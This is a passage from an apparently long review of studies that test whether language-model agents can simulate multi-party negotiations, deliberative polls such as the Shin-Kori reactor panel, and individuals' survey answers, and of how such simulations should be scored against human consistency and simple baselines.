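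Andric ran every scenario 15 times with each model, under three conditions. In the first, the agents had no private notes. In the second, he switched on the model's reasoning mode, which lets it think before answering. In the third, each agent kept a private notebook with five headings: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state of the talks, its view of the other parties and the open issues. Adding up the three scenarios gives these numbers of agreements:

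| Model | No notes | Reasoning, no notes | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | no reasoning mode | 32 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

Without the notebook, 314 of 315 negotiations ended in no agreement. With it, 141 of 180 ended in agreement, nearly always a compromise. Gemini and DeepSeek almost always reached agreement with the notebook, while GPT-5.2 did so only slightly more than half the time.

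Andric tried to find out what made the difference, mostly with Gemini. Longer answers, other kinds of notebook, free-form private thinking and more randomness in the model's choice of words had no effect. When he gave the agents an accurate, ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns were left, they made a counter-proposal on every one of 225 turns. The notes worked only when the agents wrote them themselves. Why this works is unclear, though Andric suggests that the notes help an agent see when a deal is close.

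This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what five parties would have agreed to. The parties, their goals and the deadline stayed the same, but a few lines about note-taking changed the outcome from no agreement to a compromise. Ali's three-party games changed in a similar way when the prompt included an extra line of information. A designer can keep adjusting the prompt until the agreement they expect appears, or stop sooner if they expect deadlock.

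Reading the transcripts might not reveal the problem. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek's agents seemed to negotiate the electricity rules in a lively, realistic way. They softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves, but all 15 ended without agreement. In the closing turns of every run, at least one agent was still rejecting a core demand, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs. The problem was easier to spot with GPT-5.2 with reasoning, because its agents answered every turn of every run with a counter-proposal.

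### Rejecting a simulation without matching human data

No human groups played Andric's scenarios, so he couldn't compare the simulated endings with real ones. Instead, he asked whether the simulated endings were plausible for any group of people. He calls this a two-sided plausibility screen, because a simulation can fail it if its groups agree too rarely or too often.

The human results used for comparison come from other negotiations. In ultimatum games, where one player proposes a split of some money and the other can only accept or refuse, people refuse about 16% of offers on average. In negotiation experiments, most talks end in a deal. When American agencies negotiate regulations with the affected parties, roughly a third of the proceedings reach full consensus. These rates differ a lot, but none is close to 0% or 100%. Andric adds that no documented kind of multi-party bargaining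 ends the same way every time.

Fifteen identical endings could still be luck, so the screen uses a confidence bound. When all *n* runs end the same way, the lower 95% bound on the underlying rate (using a method called the Wilson interval) is

n / (n + 1.96²)

For 15 failures out of 15, the lower bound on the failure rate is 15/18.84, or 0.80, so the data are hard to reconcile with a simulator that fails less than 80% of the time. For the 135 runs with reasoning, the bound is 0.97, although combining them assumes that the three models and three scenarios share one failure rate. Agents with notebooks can be unrealistic in the opposite way, by compromising too often. Gemini's agents compromised in 42 of 45 runs, which gives a lower bound of 0.82 on their compromise rate, and Andric rejects that rate too. He uses the notebook only to show that agreement was possible, and does not claim that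 it makes the agents realistic.

The screen is attractive because it needs no new experiment. A researcher who simulates the neighbours' bargain has no real one to compare it with, but if every simulated pair of neighbours in the country quarrels over the fence, the researcher can conclude that something is wrong with the simulation.

The main objection is that people might fail to agree in these scenarios too. The authority settles whatever the parties don't, and there is no penalty for waiting, so a party that expects a favourable ruling has little reason to give way. Andric accepts that this probably makes agreement rarer than usual. To show that holding out isn't the only sensible strategy, he had simple programs play the first trading scenario under the same rules. Programs that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, and those that accepted any good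 enough offer did so in 7. Programs that never conceded, or conceded only after someone else had, never reached agreement.

This shows that agreement was possible, but not that people would have reached it, because Andric chose the programs and people may not behave like any of them. The base rates also come from many different disputes, while each simulated scenario is a set of variations on one. In some disputes nearly everyone would agree, for example that a borrowed pen should go back to its owner, and a correct simulation of that case would fail a screen that rejects universal agreement. So failure across a varied set of disputes is strong evidence against a simulator, but failure on a single dispute is weaker evidence. Andric's negative result is still a convincing warning, because four different models produced the same ending in three scenarios and no known human group is that uniform.

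Passing the screen is much less informative, because the screen measures only how often each kind of ending occurs, not the terms, the division of gains or which parties agreed. A program that ignored the briefs and tossed a coin to decide whether the parties agreed would pass easily. So would a simulation of the neighbours in which 80% of pairs agree, as real pairs do, but always on P, the first neighbour's favourite. Andric says that he is testing necessary conditions and that passing does not certify a simulator.

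In his first trading scenario, GPT-5.2 with a notebook reached agreement in a third of its runs (5 of 15), about the rate at which real negotiated regulations reach full consensus. Nothing suggests that this match is more than a coincidence. The program counted a compromise when only two of the five parties kept conceding, which is far short of full consensus, and the same model reached agreement in 13 of 15 runs over electricity.

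Testing how well simulated negotiations match real ones would require human participants. If 15 groups of five people played the trading scenario with the same briefs and deadline and 4 groups agreed, the 95% interval for the human agreement rate would run from about 11% to 52%. A researcher could then reject agents that never agree or always agree, but could not confidently choose whether GPT-5.2, with 5 agreements in 15, or GPT-4.1, with 9, better matches the human rate. The researcher would also have to compare the terms of the human and simulated agreements.

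## Do simulated groups change their minds as real groups did?

People can also work through a public question by discussing it, without trading private gains as bargainers do. The best records of such discussions come from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. In each poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, receives balanced information, discusses the issue and answers the survey again.

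Because the same people answer before and after the discussion, a researcher can score a simulation on how opinions change as well as on where they start. Suppose support for a tax rises from 40% to 60% in a real panel. A simulation that starts and ends at 60% gets the final figure right but misses the 20-point rise. One that goes from 30% to 50% is ten points too low both times but predicts the rise correctly.

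Deliberative polls approximate some idealising conditions, since participants learn about the issue and hear both sides. But a poll ends with a count of opinions. If 60% support a tax, the other 40% haven't agreed to it, so a simulation that predicts the count hasn't predicted terms that everyone would accept.

### Wrong opinions from the start

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on South Korean politics. It first checked whether persona agents express the same opinions as the people they represent. The main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, answered eight policy questions from two national surveys as each of 640 invented Koreans, who were each given a short life story.

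The personas' answers differed widely from the public's. Only 11% of the personas preferred tax breaks for couples and parents to cash payments, compared with 56% of Koreans. Almost every persona preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave pay, but only 61% of Koreans did. The average gap over the eight questions was 31 points for GPT-6-sol and between 23 and 31 points for the other models. Guessing 50% for every question would have given an average gap of about 9 points.

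The personas also did poorly on differences between groups. In 110 comparisons, such as men against women, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with 10 ties. Personas within the same group were too alike. On three environmental questions, two personas of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same two options nearly half the time, while two real Koreans matched on those traits did so less than a tenth of the time.

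More detailed personas didn't eliminate the gap. It averaged 41 points with no persona, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 with the life story added. Jang and colleagues had simplified the survey questions to a choice between two positions, but the gap was about as large when they used the original questionnaires.

### Changing sides without hearing anyone

Jang and colleagues then put the agents in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent read the discussion so far and added two to four sentences. The agents also stated their positions privately before the debate and after each round.

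Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. Seven questions had enough personas to form evenly split groups, and on six of them the split turned into a clear majority. The agents also responded to one another's points more often as the debate went on, so the changes looked like persuasion.

To test the effect of debate, Jang and colleagues ran the same agents as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier statements. The results were nearly the same. On climate strategy, an average of 5.95 of the six GPT-6-sol agents in a room finished on the same side after debates, and 6.00 after monologues. The widest gap was on how to enforce environmental policy, where the average was 2.50 after debates and 1.95 after monologues. In five of the six models, the average difference was less than half an agent per room, even allowing for chance.

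Hearing other agents had a small effect. For GPT-6-sol, a room's final count differed between debate and monologue by about a third of an agent more than between two runs of the same monologue. The control shows that a change of opinion after a lively exchange is poor evidence that the exchange caused the change. It doesn't prove that the agents are unlike people, because people may also change their minds through private reflection, and no human group took part in a monologue version.

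The agents' own words had a much larger effect. About half of the GPT-6-sol agents changed sides when the prompt left out their starting positions, but almost none did when one extra line in the first round stated them. In the other models, the share fell from 40–50% to 1–27%. A designer can therefore make a group persuadable or stubborn by changing a single line, much as Andric's notebooks turned deadlock into compromise.

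Readers of the transcripts would struggle to notice any of this. Two other language models rated the monologues at least as highly as the debates for reasoning, respect and concern for the common good.

### Rerunning a poll on two nuclear reactors

A real poll provides a harder test. In 2017 the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, halted work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a panel of citizens whether to resume it. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, the organisers surveyed 20,000 people and selected 500 of those willing to take part. Over 33 days, the participants received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures, and could question experts. The 471 who stayed to the end then met for three days, listened to both sides and talked in moderated groups of nine or ten. In the final vote, 59.5% favoured resuming construction,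 and Moon accepted the result.

Jang and colleagues used records from the first survey to create 498 simulated agents per model, matching the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. Each agent's profile gave its age, sex, province, occupation and party, but left out its initial opinion. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table gives the percentage who favored resuming among those who took a side.

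| | First survey | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

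All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real result, so agreement between models did not mean they were right. A forecast copied from the panel's first survey would have missed the final figure by 2.2 points, while the closest simulated debate, run with GPT-4.1-mini, missed it by 10.1 points.

Checking every stage exposed errors that a single comparison would have missed. After reading the summaries, Qwen's agents were within about 2 points of the panel, but their support had fallen from 89.0% to 61.4% while the panel's had risen slightly. Claude-Haiku-5.5's agents started within 6 points of the panel, but their support fell by 17 points when they read the summaries.

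The panel's steady percentage also hides a large drop in undecided members, from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end. As a share of all members, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. When the agents could also reserve judgement, 11% to 67% did so at the start, depending on the model. After the debate, 13% to 29% of a model's agents would have had to change their answers to match the panel's final split. By the same measure, two random samples from the same population would differ by about 3%.

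The debates may have added so little partly because the agents discount what others tell them. Jang and colleagues showed each agent an argument against its current view and varied only the label giving the argument's source. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own last statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labelled as an expert's and 18% when it was labelled as another participant's. In all six models, agents switched less often when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. A simulated panel of such agents will tend to underestimate how much its members can persuade one another.

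The rerun involved much less information and discussion than the real event. The agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, spoke three times and had only five personal facts to draw on. With more material, they might have changed their minds more realistically. But the short debate doesn't explain the errors in the first survey, which the panel also answered before receiving any information.

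The organisers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare only totals. If ten people switch from halting to resuming and ten others switch the other way, the totals stay the same, and a simulation in which nobody changes sides would match them. Jung (2017) reported in the *Korea Times* that, according to the head of the commission, many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views. Totals can't show whether the simulated young people who changed sides match the real ones who did.

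### Giving the plant a false name

The Shin-Kori case was widely reported, so its outcome may have been in the models' training data and influenced the simulation. When Jang and colleagues asked directly, all six models gave the correct answer, that the panel had recommended resuming construction, but the persona agents still favoured halting it.

The researchers repeated the simulation with an invented plant called Garam to test whether this knowledge had affected the results. No model's final result came more than 2 points closer to the panel's, and three moved further away. Knowing the outcome therefore doesn't explain why the simulations went wrong, and would more likely have made them more accurate.

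The plant's real name may even have helped some of the models. Without it, final support for resuming fell from 45.0% to 18.7% for GPT-6-luna and from 36.9% to 20.3% for Claude-Haiku-5.5. The name may have pulled their agents towards the known result, though it could also have led them to draw on other facts about the plant. The disguise was also incomplete. The summaries still mentioned the Fukushima accident, an earthquake in the Korean city of Gyeongju and the project's real costs, so a model could have recognised the case. The check makes leakage an unlikely cause of the failure, but if a simulation had succeeded, ruling out leakage would have required a better disguise.

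### Americans and "those people"

A second test used America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered voters. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave language models 13 facts about each voter and asked the models 72 questions from the poll, both before and after a balanced briefing.

The clearest failures were on five questions about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party. Participants rated statements such as "They are not thinking clearly" from 0 to 10. In the table, a negative change means less hostility.

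| | Average change | Personas | Questions asked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | – | 72 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 526 | 72 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 526 | 20 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 100 | 20 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 100 | 20 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 100 | 20 | Rigidity |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile when people became less so. The personas of Gemini, Claude and Llama became less hostile, but by more than people did, and DeepSeek's hardly changed.

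The sizes of the overshoots need correcting, however. Agreeing with four of the statements expresses hostility, but agreeing with the fifth grants that the other side has good reasons. People's agreement with the fifth rose by a full point, and Wali and Tayyab included it in the average without reversing its scale, so the rise counted as added hostility. With the scale reversed, the average changes are about −0.62 for people, −1.31 for Gemini and +0.53 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction, but Gemini's change is about 2 times as large as people's, instead of 6.5 times. The overshoots of Claude and Llama would presumably shrink too.

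Three of the models simulated only 100 of the voters, so comparisons between models are rough. Only GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions. Its answers changed in the opposite direction from people's on four of the five questions about the other party and on 12 of the 47 about policy. Five questions are too few to establish that reversals are more common on questions about the other party, and on one of the four that reversed, people had barely moved (−0.01).

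Wali and Tayyab suggest that the models fall back on a stereotype of a partisan instead of working through the briefing, which they call "self-sycophancy". When they rewrote the five questions to name a party, GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile to the other party (+0.24) and much less critical of their own (−1.09), while Gemini's became less hostile to the other party (−0.34) and more critical of their own (+0.42). This fits the idea that each model has its own stereotype, though Wali and Tayyab accept that behaviour alone can't reveal the mechanism.

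Wali and Tayyab also replaced the political briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. Both GPT-5.1 and Gemini then moved by −0.75. They infer that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. But the unrelated articles also reduced simulated partisans' hostility more than deliberation reduced real partisans' hostility. Part of any simulated change may therefore come from the extra text in the prompt. They didn't measure how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question again.

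The voters also met in moderated groups and questioned competing experts, whereas the models only read a briefing. DeepSeek's lack of movement might be a fair prediction for people who read a leaflet at home. *DeliberationBench* (2026) shows that the format can matter for people too. In that study, 4,088 Americans discussed questions from two earlier deliberative polls with a language model. Their opinions became slightly more spread out, while opinions in the original polls had moved closer together.

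Adding discussion to the simulation didn't reliably help. When the personas could read one another's comments, GPT-5.1's change improved, falling from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's overshoot nearly tripled.

### Following each person

Better data on individuals exist for shorter conversations. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports conversations among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement, such as "Euthanasia can be justified", posted a short message, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and then rated the statement again. The researchers know what every participant read before each reply, so they can build an agent for each person and see whether it changes its mind when that person did.

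Without further training, the simulated groups converged too strongly. Chuang and colleagues then fine-tuned three smaller models on the human conversations. Fine-tuning reduced the excess agreement for new groups and new topics. However, the models still didn't reproduce how individuals revised their opinions.

That is more encouraging than the Korean results, because human data seems able to correct some of the errors. However, the sessions lasted under half an hour and included no expert information, so we can infer little from them about what people would think after a month of study. And if a simulation tends to make everyone converge, its final consensus is weak evidence that the real people would have reached one.

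### Replacing one person at a time

In a substitution test, a model replaces one real participant rather than the whole group, and the researcher checks whether the group's result changes. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried this with British groups of three to five people in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*.

Each participant wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model acting as mediator turned the opinions into a draft statement, everyone criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write the criticism in a participant's place, using that person's opinion, the draft, and what the person had written about other questions. They tested the models on 330 discussions whose participants and questions weren't in the training data.

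Jarrett and colleagues argue that a substitute should be judged by its effect on the participants rather than by how closely its words match the person's. Comparing words is too strict because a different phrasing may not matter, and too lenient because small mistakes can grow as the discussion continues. Let *x* be the revised statement with the real criticisms, *y* the one with simulated criticisms, and gᵢ(x) how strongly participant *i* agrees with *x*. A good substitute makes gᵢ(y) equal to gᵢ(x) on average. For example, if a participant would rate *x* 6 out of 7 and *y* 4 out of 7, the substitution has lowered that person's agreement by two points.

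Models without the extra training made the statements noticeably less acceptable. The trained models reduced acceptability little or not at all, even when they replaced every participant's criticism. In a separate comparison, another language model judged how well each statement matched the original. Replacing one person made only a modest difference, even when the substitute was poor, but replacing the whole group separated good substitutes from bad ones much more clearly. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to ignore unusual criticisms, so a substitute can pass the one-person test when the person it replaces would have had little influence.

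The success is also narrow, because the real participants still wrote their own opinions and the substitutes supplied only the later criticisms. Participants never saw one another's contributions, so the test didn't measure whether a model would respond to other people as the real person would. A separate model, rather than the participants themselves, estimated how much each person would agree with the result. Two quite different statements could also receive the same ratings.

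Even so, the design would suit simulated agreements. A researcher could have fifty pairs of neighbours bargain over a fence, then give new people the same instructions and have each bargain with a model in place of the other neighbour. New people would be better because the original neighbours would remember their first deal. If the two sets of deals differed, the researcher would know that the model was a poor stand-in, without having to simulate both sides.

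### Collecting arguments instead of predicting votes

Jang and colleagues suggest also using simulated deliberation to bring out arguments for people to consider. Their GPT-6-sol agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons each in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides. A council could read these reasons before a public meeting and prepare better information, without claiming to know how the meeting would vote.

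A setup that can't predict how opinions change may still be good for collecting arguments. In rooms where the prompt fixed the agents' positions and nobody switched, more agents gave reasons for both sides than in rooms where nearly half switched.

The reasons a simulated group gives still need their own test. Jang and colleagues couldn't provide one because their surveys recorded only opinions. In the Shin-Kori poll, each discussion group chose questions to put to the two sides' representatives. If a record of those questions exists, researchers could count how many of them a simulation misses. These omissions would matter more than any silly arguments the simulation adds, because a reader can dismiss a silly argument but won't notice that one is missing.

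A simulation of the two neighbours might list concerns about a tall fence, such as that it would shade the vegetable patch or that nobody has offered to paint it. The neighbours can use this list even if the simulation doesn't correctly predict which design they choose. But the list can't include reasons that only one of them knows, like the family history behind a hand-carved mailbox, so both neighbours need a chance to add to it before anyone treats it as complete.

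## How consistent would the people themselves be?

The second neighbour might say in May that he would pay $1,000 towards a new fence, and in June that he would pay $1,200, although nothing about the fence or his finances has changed. A simulation that predicts $1,000 matches his May answer but not his June one, and no amount of information about him in May would have prevented the mismatch.

Researchers allow for this by measuring test-retest consistency, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later. They then divide the simulation's accuracy by it:

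normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy ÷ people's test-retest consistency

Suppose a simulation matches 68% of people's answers, and the same people repeat 80% of their answers when asked again two weeks later. Dividing 0.68 by 0.80 gives a normalised accuracy of 85%. Some of the simulation's misses come from careless clicks and passing moods, which a model cannot reasonably be expected to foresee.

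A simulation can score above 100%, so 100% is only a rough standard. Suppose a woman says yes to a question nine times in ten, at random. Two of her answers match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), because either could be the rare no. A simulation that always predicts yes, her usual answer, is right 90% of the time, so it predicts her better than her own previous answer does, and its normalised accuracy is about 110% (0.9 / 0.82).

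### Two hours with an interviewer

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) introduced this way of scoring persona agents. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games. A language model read each person's transcript and answered as that person. In the first version of the study, the agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own.

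Agents built from one real person's records are often called digital twins. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a public dataset for building them, drawn from 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions. The last of four surveys repeated 88 of those questions, and the twins predicted the answers without seeing them. The scoring gives partial credit, so a prediction of 6 when the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 83% accurate. The twins scored 71.7% and the people's own repeated answers scored 81.7%. Dividing the first score by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%.

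These figures look close to perfect partly because even random guessing scores high. It scored 59.2% in the same test, which is a normalised accuracy of 72%. The twins' score was a little over halfway from that to the people's own score.

### What a typical answer already gets right

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the same dataset to join 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They registered all 164 outcomes in advance and compared the twins with simulations given less information about each person.

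| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Predictions from the full record were 0.002 more accurate than predictions from 14 demographic facts alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The correlation column shows only a weak tendency, on a given question, for people with higher answers to have twins with higher answers.

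The two studies used the same people and much the same twins, yet one sounds like a success and the other like a failure. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain why in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They predicted each person's answer to a question by averaging everyone else's answers, using no information about the person. When they reconstructed Toubia and colleagues' test, this baseline reached 92.6% of people's own retest accuracy, while the language model reached 89.0%. The baseline also beat the language model in the three other datasets they examined.

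The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the baseline uses other people's answers to the same question, which the models did not have. A model that can estimate the average answer without a survey is useful. But if an agent scores 88% and the street's average answer would score higher, the 88% is no evidence that the agent captures anything specific to the neighbor it simulates.

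Perhaps people are so erratic that nothing beyond the average can be predicted. Ahn and colleagues tested this with the repeated questions. They subtracted the average answer to each question and divided the remaining variation into three parts:

- 6.4% came from a person's general tendency, such as giving higher answers than other people to most questions.
- 54.8% came from a person's stable reaction to a particular question, such as loving jazz but hating cilantro.
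- 38.8% was noise, which changed from one occasion to the next.

So most of the variation was stable. The language model recovered about a tenth of the stable reactions to particular questions, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. These reactions matter most in a bargain, because the owner of the hand-carved mailbox may be easygoing about his property in general but refuse to let anyone touch that one object.

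Fine-tuning on human answers made the spread of simulated answers more realistic, but the answers matched individual people less well. In the data from the 19 studies, the spread grew from 63% of the human spread to 93%, while the model recovered less than half as much of people's stable reactions as before.

### A better result, except where money changes hands

Park and colleagues have since revised their study using Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and now also report simple baselines. The percentages in the last column are accuracy divided by people's own consistency.

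| General Social Survey | Exact matches | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Agent with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Agent with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Agent with interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An agent that knew only demographic facts scored 76%, barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. The agent with both interview and surveys scored two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the people's own consistency. It also agreed more often with the person it represented than with a simulation that had no personal information. This is good evidence that a strong model with the right material can predict individuals.

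Having "the right material" matters a lot. The interview transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten, even after the researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview. Similarly, Ahn and colleagues' twins recovered a fair amount of people's stable reactions to ten policy questions, but almost none of their stable reactions to 29 questions on other topics. Someone's opinions on taxes and policing are a decent guide to their opinion on immigration, but perhaps not to what they would accept for a strip of lawn.

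The economic games are closer to bargaining, since players decide how much money to share, whether to trust a stranger and whether to cooperate. The extra information made no difference in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for agents with demographic facts. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own repeated choices differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the agents' errors to their behaving more like textbook profit-maximisers than people do. Toubia and colleagues found a related problem when about 45% of their participants, but only 4% of the twins, turned down a risky vaccine that would have halved their chance of dying.

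None of this tests whether a twin can stand in for someone. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), existing benchmarks mainly measure how well twins predict answers researchers already have, not whether the personal information is strong and stable enough for researchers to ask fewer people.

### From six people to one agreement

Suppose six residents each support a plan for a shared garden, and each would repeat that position 80% of the time if asked again. If their answers vary independently, all six would repeat it only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The residents' own consistency would therefore set a very low standard for a simulation that had to reproduce all six positions.

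The group's decision may be much steadier than that, or less steady, depending on how it decides and how close the decision was.

| First vote | Rule | Chance that the plan passes again |
|---|---|---|
| Six to none | Everyone must agree | 26% |
| Six to none | At least four must agree | 90% |
| Four to two | At least four must agree | 56% |

The residents are equally likely to change their minds in every row. Under a majority rule, one person changing their mind rarely changes the result unless the vote was close, but under a unanimity rule any one of them can block the plan.

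People also tend to waver together. If all six would change their minds only after reading the same newspaper story, they would all hold firm 80% of the time instead of 26%. Talking to one another also affects them. Five confident supporters may persuade a hesitant sixth to keep supporting the agreement, or a hesitant resident who speaks first may unsettle the others. Nobody can calculate from the individual figures which effect is stronger, so researchers have to give many groups the same task.

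### Many juries, one case

The best-known study of this kind is *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman. They recruited more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service and formed over 500 mock juries to consider cases about punitive damages, money that a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment. Each juror made a private judgment before the jury deliberated.

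Deliberation in six-person juries made the dollar awards even less predictable than the jurors' private figures. It also raised the awards, and 27% of the juries chose an amount at least as high as the highest any member had named beforehand. When the juries rated on a fixed scale how severe the punishment should be, deliberation made high ratings higher and low ratings lower.

The same three researchers had argued in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998) that people largely agree about how outrageous an act is but have no common way of turning outrage into dollars. Fifty pairs of neighbours might likewise all agree that whoever let the old fence rot should pay more, but settle on fifty different amounts. If so, a researcher should expect a simulation to predict who pays more, but allow much more error in the amount.

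Evidence from citizens' panels is mixed. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie had five groups from liberal Boulder, Colorado, and five from conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. After talking, the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and opinions within each group were closer together. Repeating the exercise only in Boulder would have produced stable results, but they would have been a poor forecast for groups in Colorado Springs.

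Groups with a mix of views and a moderator seem less prone to this. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) studied 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found no strong or routine tendency for groups to become more alike internally or more extreme. A poll's overall result is steadier still because it averages many groups, which a single bargain does not.

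Business schools produce many repeats of the same negotiation, because teachers give every pair in a class the same exercise. Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First Offers as Anchors*, ran three experiments of this kind and found that whichever side made the first offer generally got the better deal. So pairs with identical instructions reached different prices partly because of who made the first offer, as bargaining theory would suggest.

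In *Are Some Negotiators Better Than Others?* (2008), Elfenbein, Curhan and colleagues had people negotiate several times with different partners. Stable differences between individuals explained 46% of the variation in how well they did. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate particular people, since there is something consistent about them to learn. But the other 54% came from the pairing, the circumstances and luck, and a perfect model of each negotiator alone might predict none of it.

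Green's role-plays give a rough estimate of how often two groups reach the same agreement. In the nurses' strike, 18 of 22 groups matched the real settlement. Two groups picked at random would therefore match each other about two-thirds of the time, even though they had read the same briefs and chose from only three outcomes. A simulation that always predicted the real settlement would have matched 82% of the groups, so its normalised accuracy would have been about 120%.

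### Nothing to repeat

To normalise the score for the two neighbours, a researcher would have to know how consistently they bargain. They have never bargained, so there are no results to compare. If they bargained twice now, they would remember the first deal when making the second, and might repeat it out of habit or try to win back what they had lost.

Using other pairs avoids the memory problem, but the variation between pairs combines each pair's own inconsistency with real differences in what people want. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, where half chose Q, two randomly chosen pairs would reach the same outcome about a third of the time. A simulation that always answered Q would have a normalised accuracy of nearly 150% without ever predicting a failed negotiation, which is another reason to forecast the whole spread of outcomes.

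The choice of questions can also make a simulation look more accurate than it is. For example, a test might have 90 easy questions, such as whether to return a borrowed pen, and 10 contested ones, such as who should pay for the fence. People give the same answer again 99% of the time on the easy questions and 80% on the contested ones. The simulation is right 98% of the time on the easy questions but only 50% on the contested ones.

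The simulation scores 93.2% overall against the people's own consistency of 97.1%, so its normalised accuracy is 96%. But nobody needs a simulation for easy questions like the one about the pen. On the contested questions alone, its normalised accuracy is 63%, and if those are yes-or-no questions, its raw accuracy is no better than chance.

Questions that people answer very inconsistently cause the opposite problem. If people repeat a yes-or-no answer only 55% of the time, a coin toss has a normalised accuracy of 91%. Researchers should report the raw accuracy, the consistency and a simple baseline separately for each kind of question, as the revised version of Park and colleagues' study largely does.

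### When the simulation repeats itself

Designers often run a simulation many times, reword the prompt or switch models, and are reassured when the answer stays the same. These checks measure the simulation's reliability, meaning whether it gives the same result under the same or similar conditions. They don't measure how consistent the people themselves would be, and neither reliability nor the people's consistency shows whether the simulation is correct.

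A standard formula, Spearman's correction, keeps them apart. It estimates how strongly two sets of answers would correlate if neither contained random noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(people's reliability × simulation's reliability)

On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' best agents had an observed correlation of 0.64 with the people they represented. People's own answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.76. Correcting for inconsistency in both the people and the agents raised the 0.64 to 0.74, which implies that the agents' answers correlated at roughly 0.98 from one run to the next. The agents were far more consistent than the people, so running them again would have produced nearly the same errors. People's inconsistency doesn't explain the remaining gap between 0.74 and 1, because the correction already accounts for it.

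Agreement between different models is only slightly more reassuring, because companies train them on much of the same text. All six models in the rerun of the Korean reactor poll ended with the same wrong majority.

Reliability checks can still expose a bad simulation. Suppose the simulated neighbours choose P when the prompt lists her first and R when it lists him first. Real neighbours would never see the prompt, so at least one of those answers results from the order in which it lists them. Variation between identical runs is harder to judge. It could be a fault, or it could be an accurate forecast that some pairs like these would choose P and others R. The only way to tell is to count what real pairs choose.

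## What do forecasts registered before a study add?
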